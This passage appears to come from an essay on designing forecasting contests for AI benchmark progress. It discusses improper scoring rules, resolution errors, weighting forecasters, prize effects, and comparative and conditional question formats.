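Companies also choose which results to publish and when. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a company will have a model able to pass 80% on a benchmark by December, and a 70% chance that the company will then publish the result in time. The forecaster should then give a 42% chance to the usual question, which is whether a passing result will be published by December. If the company delays publication until January, two forecasters both lose points because of the delay, one who said 90% because they overrated the technology and one who said 60% because they judged it well. The organiser can reduce this problem by naming an independent tester, the models it will test, and the date, version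 and number of attempts. This costs money, and the tester cannot test a model that the company does not share.

Another weakness of questions about passing a threshold is that they can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. Some platforms average a forecaster's daily scores over the time the question was open. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* shows that this rule, then in use on Good Judgment Open, is not proper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and otherwise will not happen within the year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only a twenty-sixth of it otherwise, so the best strategy is to say 74% for those two weeks. Forecasters would have the same incentive to overstate the probability just before a major model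 release. Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length removes this incentive.

Later corrections can also reorder a leaderboard, as the revised OSWorld score did. Even occasional wrong rulings affect how people should answer. Paleka and colleagues consider a well-calibrated forecaster facing questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the organiser settles 5% of them wrongly, this forecaster gets a better log score by keeping every forecast between about 9% and 91%. An organiser can keep a copy of the original benchmark, state in advance which version counts, and recalculate the ranking under the other version to check whether the choice of version changes who wins the prize.

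### Paying the best forecasters or averaging everyone

Selecting forecasters can help because poor ones add error to an average. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research by the psychologist Jack Soll and two colleagues, who recommend averaging only the top judges when past performance allows a ranking. This "select crowd" keeps some of the benefit of averaging without depending on one person. An organiser can also keep everyone and give the better forecasters more weight. Huang, Broomell and Golman write in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that such weighting requires the judges' accuracy to be known and stable. A single year of benchmark questions is not enough to establish how accurate each forecaster is or whether that accuracy is stable.

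In the expert panel's FrontierMath forecasts, 62 of every 100 units of the typical expert's squared error are shared with the rest of the panel. Averaging several hundred forecasts removes nearly all of the other 38, leaving an error of about 62. If an organiser instead averaged five experts whose individual errors had half the usual variance, the error would be 62 + 19/5, or about 66, which is worse than averaging everyone. The five would do better only if they also judged the pace of progress better than the rest, though a small advantage would be enough. If the whole panel misses by 9.7 points on average, the five would need a shared miss of less than about 9.4 points. But each year provides only about one observation of who judges the pace well, so finding such people could take many years.

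Competition can also make the average forecast worse. When Metaculus held a contest on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, so few people joined the first round that the organisers began requiring participants to each post at least three comments. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* cites a leading forecaster who said they had commented less over time, especially in contests with money at stake, because sharing ideas helps rivals. A prize may therefore improve the winner's forecasts but leave other forecasters less informed.

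Money spent on data helps every forecaster. For example, correcting the outdated starting score for Cybench would have removed nearly half of the AI Digest respondents' error. No plausible way of choosing among the respondents would have reliably removed as much, and checking the starting score would have taken only a few hours. A published trend model would also give the organiser a baseline for judging whether anyone's advice is worth buying.

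The argument for rewarding skill is stronger when the forecaster is a program. The organiser can test it on thousands of past answers and, if the rules require winners to release their code, anyone can use the method afterwards. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 bot tournament and concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the software built around them makes a much larger difference. Of the 39, 29 were prize winners, so the survey may have missed what the weaker bots did differently. But if Metaculus is right, a prize for the best software rewards something that other people can copy, unlike one person's judgment.

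### Questions that depend less on the pace of progress

An organiser can reduce shared error by asking forecasters to compare benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster's error in log-odds is g + a on one benchmark and g + b on another, where g comes from misjudging the pace of progress. The error in the predicted gap between the two is a − b, so g cancels. For example, a forecaster predicts top scores of 50% and 73%, and the outcomes are 73% and 88%. Both forecasts are too low by about one unit of log-odds, but the predicted gap in log-odds is right.

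The cancellation is only partial if one benchmark responds more strongly to general progress than the other. Comparisons also provide fewer independent questions than there are pairs. Five benchmarks form ten pairs, but once the gaps between the first benchmark and the other four are known, the other six gaps follow from them. And if one top score is already 90% and another is 20%, asking which will be higher in December does not test skill, so it is better to ask which will rise more in log-odds.

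The organiser can get many more questions by asking which of two existing systems will score higher on a new test, and these questions can resolve within days. Misjudging the test's difficulty also has little effect on the comparison, because it shifts both predicted scores in the same direction. The organiser still needs a baseline, because choosing the newer system was right for 64% of the pairs Shan and colleagues examined. Pairing systems released in the same month would make that rule nearly useless, so knowledge of the systems would matter more.

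Comparisons leave out the forecaster's view of the pace of progress, which may be what a government most wants to know. An organiser can ask about it once, for instance with Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, and make the other questions conditional on the answer. A forecaster might predict a score of 60% on a particular test if the index rises by ten points during the year and 75% if it rises by twenty. The organiser then scores only the forecast for the rise closest to what happened. People have to give more answers, most of which never count, but someone who expected slow progress can still show a good understanding of a particular test in a year of fast progress. The organiser should leave that test out of the index, because otherwise the test's result would help decide which forecast counts.
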